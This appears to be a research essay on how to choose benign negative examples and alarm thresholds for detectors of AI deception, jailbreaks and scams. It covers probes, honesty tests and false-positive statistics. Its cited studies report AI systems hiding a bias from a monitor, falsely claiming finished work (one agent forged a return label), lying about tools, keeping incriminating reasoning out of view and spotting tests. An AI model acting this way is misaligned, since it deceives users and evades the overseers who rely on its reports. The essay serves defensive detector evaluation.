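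Testing on mined sets also biases comparisons against the detector used to mine them. If a developer collects 500 innocent chats because detector A flagged them, A has a false positive rate of 100% on those chats by construction. Detector B will almost certainly look better, even if it raises as many false alarms as A on a fresh sample. Developers can use such a set to study the kinds of mistakes A makes, but not to determine which detector is better.

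False positive rates on hard sets also don't describe any real population of users. The DeBERTa detector flagged 31.4% of security-related public prompts and 1.2% of ordinary ones. If 1% of a chatbot's innocent prompts resembled the security-related ones and the rest resembled the ordinary ones, the overall false positive rate would be about 1.5%. At a company whose staff ask about security in 20% of their innocent prompts, it would be about 7%. The hard set gives the false positive rate for security-related prompts, but estimating how common those prompts are requires a representative sample of the chatbot's own traffic.

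## Is ordinary assistant chat an honest control when the suspected deceiver is an AI?

A developer who uses random chats as negative examples for a jailbreak or scam detector assumes that the people in them are innocent. If the suspected deceiver is the AI, the label depends instead on whether the assistant's replies are honest. A chat about pastry is a good negative example for a jailbreak detector, but if the assistant claimed to have checked a recipe that it never opened, the same chat is mislabeled as a negative example for a detector of AI deception.

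### What a probe reads

A detector can use the AI's replies or its written reasoning. A probe instead uses the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally for each token. If h is the list of activations at one layer, the usual probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

and training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that p is high for positive examples and low for negative ones. A simpler version sets w to the average activation on the positive examples minus the average on the negative ones. Changing the negative examples therefore changes directly what the probe measures.

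Probes are appealing because they might catch a lie that the text doesn't reveal. Smith and colleagues point out that this works only if some internal pattern recurs whenever the model deceives. Human interrogators rely on such a pattern when they look for stress, although people can lie without it. If a model deceives in several unrelated ways, a probe trained on one of them may miss the rest.

### Can anyone label a reply honest?

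Smith and colleagues want a detector for strategic deception, so labeling an example requires knowing the model's beliefs and goals. Observers of animals can usually guess an animal's goal, such as food or safety, and infer its beliefs from what it does. A language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain. In a plain chat, the model also only makes statements, so observers have no separate actions to compare with those statements.

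First, deceptive behavior may be a reflex. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, training rewarded a model for favoring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, and the monitor missed it. The model may have planned to hide its bias, or it may only have acquired a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely, but telling the two apart would require careful experiments with altered scenarios.

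Role-play is another problem. A prompt from MASK, a widely used honesty test, casts the model as an agent guarding secret documents beneath the White House after a breach that nobody else knows about. When the President asked whether the documents were safe, Gemini 2.5 Pro said yes and added stage directions about its posture and gaze. MASK counts this as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues think Gemini was probably writing fiction. When they asked Gemini who would write prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

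A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. The instruction "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. If telling Gemini that it was Qwen changed its belief about itself, then its statement "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake.

These ambiguities affect negative examples as much as positive ones. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in this field, reports that existing probes often had high false positive rates on false statements labeled honest. In these examples, the model was being sarcastic, playing a "wrong answers only" game, speaking as a medieval peasant, or reciting or translating somebody else's lie. Whether these false positives are really errors depends on what the detector is meant to detect. A detector of known falsehoods arguably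 should flag a "wrong answers only" game, but a detector of deceptive intent should not.

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds. They regard all of them as useful and none as sufficient.

| Workaround | What it helps with | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect statements the model believes are false, whatever its intent | No need to establish a motive | Someone must still establish the belief, and fiction is still ambiguous |
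| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | Clear labels when the model writes that it intends to deceive | Deception that the model does not write down gets the label "honest" |
| Fine-tune a model to lie or to hold a chosen belief | More lies to study | The training may create only a reflex, or fail to create the belief |
| Study deception in real use | No artificial scenario | Each case has more possible explanations |
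| Train on simple lies and hope the detector generalizes | Simple lies are easy to produce | Nobody has confidently labeled strategic deception to test it on |

Labels based on a model's written reasoning are the greatest danger to negative examples, because they count deception as honest whenever the reasoning doesn't reveal it. Smith and colleagues considered such labels sound for 2025 models, but the labels may be less sound now. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its reasoning.

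Strategic deception is arguably too demanding a target. A false report of finished work harms the user whether or not the model planned it, and a record of what the model did can often show whether the report was false. Smith and colleagues accept that specified behaviors like this may be far easier to detect, but they doubt that detecting them would reveal much about strategic deception.

### How often ordinary replies mislead

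OpenAI has measured misleading replies in real ChatGPT traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade assistant replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The four most common kinds in GPT-5.4's traffic all involve honesty.

| Misbehavior per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 322.3 |
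| Misrepresented completion of work | 256.0 | 259.1 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 246.8 |
| Lies about tools | 65.0 | 206.8 |

For GPT-5.4, the four categories together cover 1.04% of replies if they don't overlap, and 0.32% if they overlap as much as possible. If replies are independent, a five-reply conversation has a 1.6% to 5.1% chance of containing at least one such reply. That is above the 1% contamination that distorted a low false positive rate in the earlier example.

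A fabricated fact may be an honest mistake, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 notes that the grader is less precise for this category. Without fabricated facts, the range for GPT-5.4 is 0.26 to 0.71% of replies. The grader could also miss deception that doesn't show in the model's reasoning. The sample excludes business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the rates may not hold there.

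The rates also change from model to model. Lies about tools tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite replies in existing conversations, then forecast that it would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 and conceal uncertainty 10% less often. A developer therefore needs a rate for the model that wrote the negative examples. Deliberately difficult tests can't supply that rate. In OpenAI's coding tests, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra, but OpenAI chose the tasks to elicit dishonesty and does not expect the rates to match real use.

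Ordinary traffic is not reliably honest if the detector's target is everyday misreporting. A developer could probably train on it, but would have to check the detector's alarms on it before reporting a low false positive rate. If the target is strategic deception, the same traffic may contain almost none. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents has a top severity level for misbehavior that is part of a broader misaligned plan, and only synthetic tests have triggered that level. But the monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, so this is weaker evidence about a model that hides its plans.

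### Honest, or just nothing to lie about?

Many ordinary replies are poor controls, even when correctly labeled honest, because the model had no occasion to lie. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) sampled about 100,000 conversations from WildChat. About 67% had at most two user turns, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. A reply like "Hello, how can I help?" makes no factual claim, so a probe trained with many such negatives could learn to flag any reply that does.

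Sheahan and Carroll had newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in each WildChat conversation, then used the rates of misbehavior in those replies to predict the rates in ChatGPT traffic. The predictions were off by a factor of about three on average. They were much worse for six categories associated with tools and longer tasks, including all four in the table above. WildChat therefore seems to lack many of the situations in which current models mislead people.

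Models can often distinguish the constructed tests used to elicit lies from ordinary chats. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or tests. It classified 99.99% of conversations from a set of scheming tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real ones. If a developer took positive examples from those tests and negative examples from the real chats, flagging every conversation that GPT-5.2 classified as a test would give an AUC of about 0.97, even if the model being tested had told the truth every time. A probe might learn the same shortcut from the model's activations.

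### Neutral turns in AgentDecept

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of deception by AI agents in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. Each of its 477 tasks puts the agent under pressure, such as an order from an authority, a corrupted file or a limit on searches, and each has a matching version without the pressure.

In one task, the agent had to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend, but the label was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another wrote its own "return label" file, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The two runs share the task, the apps and the obstacle, so the honest run is an excellent matched negative.

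A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged each run by comparing the agent's report with what the agent had seen and done by that point. An openly reported failure counts as non-deceptive, and an uncertain verdict counts as neither deceptive nor non-deceptive. The pressure-free run gives the judge context, but Zhang and colleagues do not assume it is honest. These labels rest on much better evidence than labels on unchecked chats, although the judge is also one of the models they tested.

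To test probes, Zhang and colleagues replayed transcripts from Gemini models through GLM-4.7-Flash, a smaller open model, and used its activations. The probes therefore had no access to Gemini's own activations as it wrote its reports. They may detect that a report conflicts with the record, but they cannot directly detect Gemini's intentions.

A probe for falsification, meaning an explicit false claim, had an AUC of 0.979 on 37 runs with falsification and 295 without. A combined detector for falsification, concealment and evasive wording had an AUC of 0.943. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

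| Neutral turns flagged | Falsifications found | Deceptive runs of any kind found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 7 of 37 (18.9%) | 7 of 39 (17.9%) |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (56.8%) | 14 of 39 (35.9%) |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) | 29 of 39 (74.4%) |

A detector can have an AUC of 0.979 and still miss most lies at a strict threshold. All 37 falsifications outscored at least 95% of the neutral turns, which is enough for an excellent AUC, but 30 did not reach the top 1%. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the 56.8% runs from 41% to 71%.

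The percentages in the first column are per turn, while the others are per run. Runs in *AgentDecept* average 16 turns, so if each turn had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, 28% of honest runs would contain at least one. The AUC implies that the figure for the 295 runs without falsification is much lower, at most 4.9%. At the 2% threshold, 16 of the 37 falsifications (43.2%) score too low to trigger an alarm, so any run without falsification that triggers one outranks all 16. If we pair each falsification with each run without falsification, 2.1% of the pairs are in the wrong order, which limits the share of the 295 that can trigger an alarm to 0.021/0.432, or 4.9%. Either the false alarms cluster in a few runs, or the neutral turns differ from the turns in these runs. The choice of neutral turns could therefore greatly affect the recall figures.

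### The same statement after opposite instructions

Natarajan and colleagues studied probes trained without ordinary chat. The researchers insert a statement such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth" as the model's reply. The instruction before it is to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world in the negative example, and a deceptive person doing so in the positive example. The probe learns to distinguish which instruction preceded the statement. It doesn't receive the last five tokens of the reply, which often determine whether the statement is true.

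This removes the reply's topic, length and wording as confounds, but the instruction becomes a confound. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instruction pairs, statements, layers and ways of selecting tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUC, while the choice of statements explained 2.5%.

On a part of MASK that pressures the model to lie about facts it knows, the standard pair had an AUC of 0.374, which is worse than guessing. The best pair, with an AUC of 0.697, told the model either to state the truth "even when it's inconvenient or unfavorable" or to give the more convenient answer even if it was inaccurate. Across ten datasets, the average AUC was 0.689 with the standard pair and 0.797 with the best pair for each dataset. The second average is optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues chose each pair by its results on the same data.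 The pair that was best on one half of a dataset was also best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

An AUC of 0.374 means that the probe tended to score honest answers higher than lies. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The standard probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. Its negative examples had paired honesty only with an instruction to be honest. Another possible explanation, based on Smith and colleagues' doubts about MASK, is that some of the "lies" may be role-play.

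Natarajan and colleagues conclude that such probes capture the intent to deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a reason for caution, because the label in this kind of training is "the instruction was deceptive", not "the model lied". If the two instructions are equally common and the model lies at rates d_honest and d_deceptive under them, the labels agree in a share

½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

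of cases. With made-up rates of 5% and 60%, they agree 77.5% of the time. If they agreed every time, the data could not show which of the two the probe had learned. In a control experiment, probes could still separate the two instructions when the reply stated nothing that could be a lie. A high AUC for telling instructions apart is therefore not evidence of lie detection.

### Honest answers under the same pressure

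The Boeing example suggests that a better negative is an honest answer from a model that had the same reason to lie. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, describes a way to collect such answers. The researchers asked a model each multiple-choice question ten times and kept the question only if the model's answer never changed. They then added a hint that pushed the model toward a different answer, and later asked whether it would have answered the same way without help. They sampled each hinted prompt up to 16 times to get both an honest and a deceptive response to the same question. This left 197 to 601 questions per model.

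| Negative example | Same as in the deceptive example | Main remaining confound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary assistant chat | Possibly only the model | Pressure, topic, and whether the conversation is a test |
| Same statement after an honest instruction | The statement | The instruction |
| Honest run without pressure | The task | The pressure |
| Honest answer under the same pressure | The task and the pressure | What the answer says |

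The last confound is the wording of the answers. If the honest answer to every question is "yes" and the lie is "no", a probe can learn to detect those two words instead of deception. Developers can prevent this by including questions for which "no" is the honest answer. The study above, which compares the same statement after opposite instructions, has the reverse strengths, so a probe that passes both tests would be more convincing than a probe that passes only one.

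Developers also need to check that the honest model encountered the pressure. When Zhang and colleagues scheduled a notice for the fifteenth turn, Gemini 3.8 Flash received it in only 9 of 24 runs, often because it had already finished. An honest run without the notice belongs in the third row of the table, even if the dataset labels it as a pressure run.

Ordinary chat is still useful for estimating how often a probe would interrupt normal use. Natarajan and colleagues subtract each probe's median score on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, so that a typical harmless reply scores zero. But half of the Alpaca replies then score at or above zero, so the median gives little information about false alarms at a strict threshold. It also doesn't show whether the probe reacts to lying or to pressure. If a probe flags honest answers under pressure nearly as often as lies, and rarely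 flags ordinary chat, it is probably detecting the pressure.

Pairs of deceptive and honest examples produced under the same pressure are hardest to collect from the models that deceive least. Among runs with a clear verdict in *AgentDecept*, the judge found deception in 114 of 459 by Gemini 3.1 Pro but in none of 472 by Claude Opus 5. A developer whose model rarely deceives may have to use deceptive examples from another model. The honest examples should then come from that other model too, so that a detector can't infer the label from which model wrote the text.

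## Which benign conversations should set the alarm threshold?

Whatever their weaknesses as training data, random chats are well suited to setting the threshold, because the false positive rate that users experience is an average over whatever they actually write. Let p(x) be the probability that an innocent conversation on the service is x. At threshold τ, the false positive rate is

F(τ) = the sum of p(x) over all conversations x that score τ or higher.

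If a developer draws innocent conversations at random from that traffic, the expected share that the detector flags is exactly F(τ). The sample doesn't need to be difficult, because chats that resemble attacks will be about as common in it as they are among innocent users. Matched and adversarial negatives contain far too many such chats, so a threshold that flags 1% of those negatives would usually be higher than necessary and let more deceivers through.

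To set the threshold, the developer scores the benign sample and chooses a cutoff that only the allowed share of conversations exceeds. With 200 conversations and an allowed false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold falls just below the tenth-highest score.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when those 200 examples are not real traffic. They applied five jailbreak detectors to four language models, using single prompts instead of conversations, and set each threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. With these thresholds, 19 of the 20 detector-model combinations flagged more than 5% of WildChat prompts. Sample size doesn't explain the excess, because one detector's false positive rate on real prompts was lower when they set its threshold with equally small samples of real users' prompts from ToxicChat instead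 of Dolly.

The Dolly thresholds also made the detectors look better at catching attacks. With a Dolly threshold, a probe on Llama 2 caught 95.4% of attacks on average but flagged 19.8% of innocent ToxicChat prompts. With a threshold from ToxicChat, it caught 70.5% of attacks and flagged 4.0% of the innocent prompts.

A detector without an adjustable threshold can have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as a judge that gives only a yes-or-no verdict. It halted none of the synthetic benign conversations but 12.8 to 14.0% of those from WildChat. Some of those halts may have been correct, because WildChat contains open misuse. Still, the result agrees with the GradSafe experiment, in which the detector flagged over 90% of real chats when its threshold was set using synthetic ones.

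### Another service's users

WildChat represents, at best, only its own traffic. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) set the thresholds of seven safety monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 opening messages from WildChat. The same thresholds flagged 2.0 to 3.6% of messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Thresholds set to flag 1% of LMSYS-Chat-1M flagged only 0.2 to 0.5% of WildChat.

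The choice of collection also changed what the monitors caught. Karne had 344 harmful requests that a model refused when they were blunt but answered when they were worded more softly. The monitor Qwen3Guard missed 245 of them with the WildChat threshold and 330 with the LMSYS-Chat-1M threshold. Both collections contain real chats, and both thresholds have a nominal false positive rate of 1%.

WildChat can also overstate false alarms. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set two of Anthropic's jailbreak defenses to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The defenses refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's own traffic. These figures include any correct refusals, so the false positive rates may be lower still.

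For a public collection to stand in for a service's own traffic, several things have to match:

- **Users.** Zhao and colleagues gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to record them. By IP address, 21.6% were in the United States, 15.6% in Russia and 10.0% in China, according to *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025). Collections of publicly shared links have a different bias. *ShareChat* (2025), which describes one, notes that people probably share the conversations they consider appropriate or valuable.
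- **Topics.** WildChat's chatbot had no tools, file uploads or web browsing, so the collection can't show how often a detector would flag someone discussing an uploaded contract.
- **Length.** As noted earlier, some detectors have more chances to raise a false alarm in long conversations. WildChat's chatbot also had no memory between sessions, whereas users of a service with memory may continue an old subject without explaining it.
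- **Language.** In Karne's samples, 46% of the WildChat messages and 79% of the LMSYS-Chat-1M messages were in English.
- **Date.** The WildChat release with a million conversations covers April 2023 to May 2024, according to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026). A detector that reads the assistant's replies would therefore be calibrated on models that are now several generations old.

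*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) warns that self-selection, the available models and the collection period may shape the patterns in WildChat. Reweighting the sample can correct for a known difference, such as language, but it can't supply conversations that the collection lacks.

Repeated users cause a separate problem, because their conversations are not independent. Suppose 10,000 chats come from 1,000 people with ten chats each, and the correlation between false alarms in any two chats by the same person is 0.2. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8, so the sample is equivalent to about 3,600 independent chats. WildChat includes scrambled IP addresses that make a rough correction possible. But *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot use changes over time, treats these addresses cautiously because several people can share one.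 It also found many prompts with identical templates, which look like automated use. LMSYS-Chat-1M has no user identifiers, so *RAW* (2026), a study of refusals in both collections, could not make this correction for LMSYS-Chat-1M.

### Sampling one's own traffic

A developer with a running service can avoid most of these mismatches by sampling its own recent conversations. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on Anthropic's live traffic for a month without letting it block anything, a method known as shadow deployment. The system flagged 0.05% of queries.

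The share of traffic that a detector flags puts an upper limit on its false positive rate, even without labels. If a share π of traffic is deceptive and the detector flags a share φ of all traffic, the false positive rate is at most φ/(1 − π). Even if 1% of queries were attacks, the limit here would be 0.0505%.

Unlabeled traffic is riskier for choosing the threshold, because hidden attacks tend to have the highest scores. Suppose a developer wants to flag 0.1% of 10,000 chats and puts the threshold just below the tenth-highest score. If the sample contains 100 attacks, the detector will flag only ten of them and miss the other 90, even if it ranks every attack above the innocent chats. The developer could prevent this by reading the 200 highest-scoring chats and removing the attacks before setting the threshold.

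### One deceptive conversation in a thousand

The scam detector's precision fell below 4% when only one conversation in a thousand was a scam. In general, if π is the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f].

For Kumar and Cummings's detector, r is 16/18 (88.9%) and f is 4/45 (8.9%). At the same base rate, 100 of every 100,000 conversations are deceptive. The detector would catch about 89 of them and also flag 8,880 of the 99,900 innocent ones, so its precision would be 89/8,969, or about 1%.

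Calculating with odds gives the same result. The detector is ten times as likely to flag a deceptive conversation as an innocent one, so an alarm raises the odds of deception from 1:999 to 10:999. The small sample doesn't change the conclusion much. Precision is 2.5% at the lower end of the 95% interval for the false positive rate (3.5%) and 0.4% at the upper end (20.7%).

The false positive rate would have to be about 0.09%, a hundredth of the measured rate, for half the alarms to be correct at this base rate and recall.

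### How many conversations are enough?

Showing that a false positive rate is below 0.1% takes thousands of conversations. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false alarms in n independent conversations is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives approximately

f = 3/n.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends this rule of three for trials with more than 30 patients in which none suffered a particular harm. If a detector raises no false alarms in 3,000 benign conversations, we can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is at most about 0.1%. With no false alarms in 45 controls, the rate could still be as high as 6.4%.

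If a developer samples exactly 3,000 conversations, a single false alarm invalidates the bound. The table shows larger samples that support the same claim while allowing some false alarms. The last column assumes that the detector's true rate of false alarms is 0.05%, well within the target.

| False alarms allowed | Conversations needed to show a rate below 0.1% | Chance that the detector passes |
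| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 76% |

A small sample also makes the threshold unreliable. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision-Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) measured this on a detector of hidden marks in AI output. The researchers randomly split 1,000 examples 20 times, each time using 200 to set a threshold for a 5% false positive rate and testing it on the other 800. The false positive rate in these tests ranged from 2.4 to 8.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so any detector with a threshold set this way on 200 examples should show a similar spread.

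All these calculations assume that future conversations come from the same population as the sample, and they can be badly wrong if that assumption fails. For example, *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a safety check that compares the text of AI agents' replies. For each of two models, Luna and Sol, the chosen threshold flagged none of 192 legitimate replies, which by the rule of three suggests a false-alarm rate of at most 1.6%. On new legitimate tasks, with different request templates and source formats, the check flagged 7.8% of Luna's replies and 35.9% of Sol's.

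### Adding up different kinds of conversation

An average over all traffic can hide a group of users whom the detector flags constantly. A developer can divide innocent traffic into groups, called strata, and measure each separately. If stratum k makes up a share wₖ of innocent conversations and has a false positive rate fₖ, the overall rate is

F = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Suppose 98% of innocent chats are ordinary and 2% look like attacks, and a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of the first group and 30% of the second. The overall false positive rate is 0.49% + 0.60% = 1.09%, and the attack-like chats produce 55% of the false alarms.

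Stratified sampling gives more precise estimates from the same number of chats. A random sample of 2,000 innocent chats would contain about 40 attack-like ones, so the standard error of their 30% false-alarm rate would be 7 percentage points. Sampling 1,760 ordinary chats and 240 attack-like ones would reduce that error to 3 points. It would also reduce the standard error of the overall false-alarm rate from 0.23 to 0.18 points.

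As with the security-related prompts in PIDS-Bench, each stratum's share still has to come from a random sample. The chats within each stratum also have to be sampled at random, which rules out attack-like chats that a researcher invented.

The rule of three also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes about drug trials. If 2% of innocent chats were attack-like, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about 200 of them. Even if the detector flagged none of those 200, its false positive rate on attack-like chats could still be 1.5%.

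### Ten thousand real chats

Of the detectors of multi-turn attacks discussed here, Corll's Peak + Accumulation has the largest test on real benign chats. It gives each user message points for suspicious phrases, such as 0.5 for telling the chatbot to take on a new role. It then calculates

score = highest message score + 0.45 × share of messages with a match + 0.15 × number of additional categories matched,

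and adds bonuses if the user escalates or keeps repeating a request. It raises an alarm at 0.7.

The formula helps explain why role-play caused some of the rule's 121 false alarms on 10,000 WildChat conversations (1.21%). A user who sets a role in one of three messages scores 0.65 and passes, while one who does so in two scores 0.80 and triggers an alarm.

By default the rule starts working after two user messages, but the test includes no WildChat conversations with fewer than three. With only two messages, a single role instruction scores 0.725, which is enough to trigger a false alarm. But shorter conversations also have fewer chances to contain such an instruction, so their false positive rate could be higher or lower than 1.21%.

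Corll labeled the WildChat conversations benign because no turn was marked toxic. This filter misses some attackers. It also removes innocent users who write crudely or ask for erotica, even though a deployed detector would have to classify their conversations too.

Corll reports a precision of 81.5% on a test set in which 5.5% of the conversations were attacks. If only one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, precision would fall to about 7%. That is much better than the geometric detector's 1%, although the two tests used different attacks and different benign chats.

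The test data may also not have been separate from the tuning data. Corll says the final results come from a 20% sample that was not used for tuning, but the tuning experiment has exactly the same totals as that sample, 588 attacks and 10,066 benign conversations. Any overlap probably had little effect on the false positive rate, because the rate only rose from 1.11% to 1.51% as Corll varied the weight on repeated matches from 0.375 to 0.6.

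### What an evaluation should report

Researchers should report false positive rates for random, matched and adversarial negatives separately. Hu and colleagues added synthetic attack-like chats to their benchmark because real safe conversations rarely resemble jailbreaks in structure. This makes the benchmark harder, but a single false positive rate for the whole mixture depends on the share of each kind. With the rates from the example above, the overall rate would be 6.4% instead of 1.09% if 20% of the test set were attack-like.

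For each set, readers need to know:

- how many conversations the detector flagged, out of how many, with a 95% interval
- the source, collection dates, languages and lengths, and any filters
- how the conversations got their labels, and how many of them a person read
- how many different users wrote them, if known
- which data set the threshold, and whether any of the same conversations appear in the test.

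Researchers should report recall at the same threshold and separately for each type of attack. In one of Tehabsim and colleagues' tests, a detector had an AUC of 0.942 on a family of attacks but caught only 11.4% of them at a false positive rate of 5.4%, compared with all of them at 7.6%.

Here is how Corll's results would look in this format.

| Negative examples | Flagged | 95% interval | Source | Basis for the label |
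| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 121 of 10,000 (1.21%) | 1.0–1.4% | WildChat, three or more user messages | No turn marked toxic |
| Matched | Not tested | | | |
| Adversarial | 0 of 60 | 0–6.0% | Built with sentences from known attacks | One suspicious message among three or four harmless ones |

The source column matters most for the adversarial row. A chat with one suspicious message out of four scores at most about 0.61 if that message matches only one category, so the formula almost guarantees that these 60 chats will pass. Innocent role-play with two matches in three messages would be a harder test.
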